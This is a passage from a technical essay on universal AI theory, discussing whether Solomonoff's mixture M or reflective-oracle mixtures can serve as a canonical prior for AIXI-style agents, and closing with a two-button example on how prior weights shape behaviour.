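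For some universal machine and some computable environment, an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead never converges to the best response under its own beliefs. The result also applies to Self-AIXI, which replaces planning with predictions of its own future actions. Wyeth and colleagues had shown that the reflective-oracle class contains a version of Self-AIXI, so belonging to that class doesn't guarantee good decisions.

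### Is M the canonical prior for an agent?

Sterkenburg describes a common Bayesian view that a prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify absolutely, so no prior is universal. M seems to be an exception because it belongs to the class it dominates. AIXI's mixture ξ also belongs to the class it dominates, but AIXI is outside that class, so the agent lacks the property that makes M special as a predictor.

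Like M, Schmidhuber's S and the universal mixtures built with reflective oracles each dominate their own class. The reflective-oracle class also contains optimal agents, which is an advantage in any world with more than one of them.

M's class has the clear advantage of not depending on an arbitrary choice, since every universal machine gives the same lower semicomputable semimeasures. Different reflective oracles give different classes, and Wyeth and colleagues point out that any measure is computable with some reflective oracle. Anyone proposing a reflective-oracle mixture as the ideal prior therefore has to say which oracle to use, and existing theory doesn't single one out.

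This advantage matters less to an agent than to a predictor. Changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to M's log loss, but it can determine what an agent does forever. In the example with two buttons, suppose the weights of the bad and good environments change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3. The total log losses of the two mixtures never differ by more than about 1.6 bits on the same history. But the expected reward for pressing the right button rises from 0.1 to about 0.3 per step, so the agent presses it. If the good environment is the true one, this agent receives five times as much reward at every step as the agent with the original weights. For an agent, M is therefore better seen as one reasonable ideal among several, though it remains special as a predictor within its own class.
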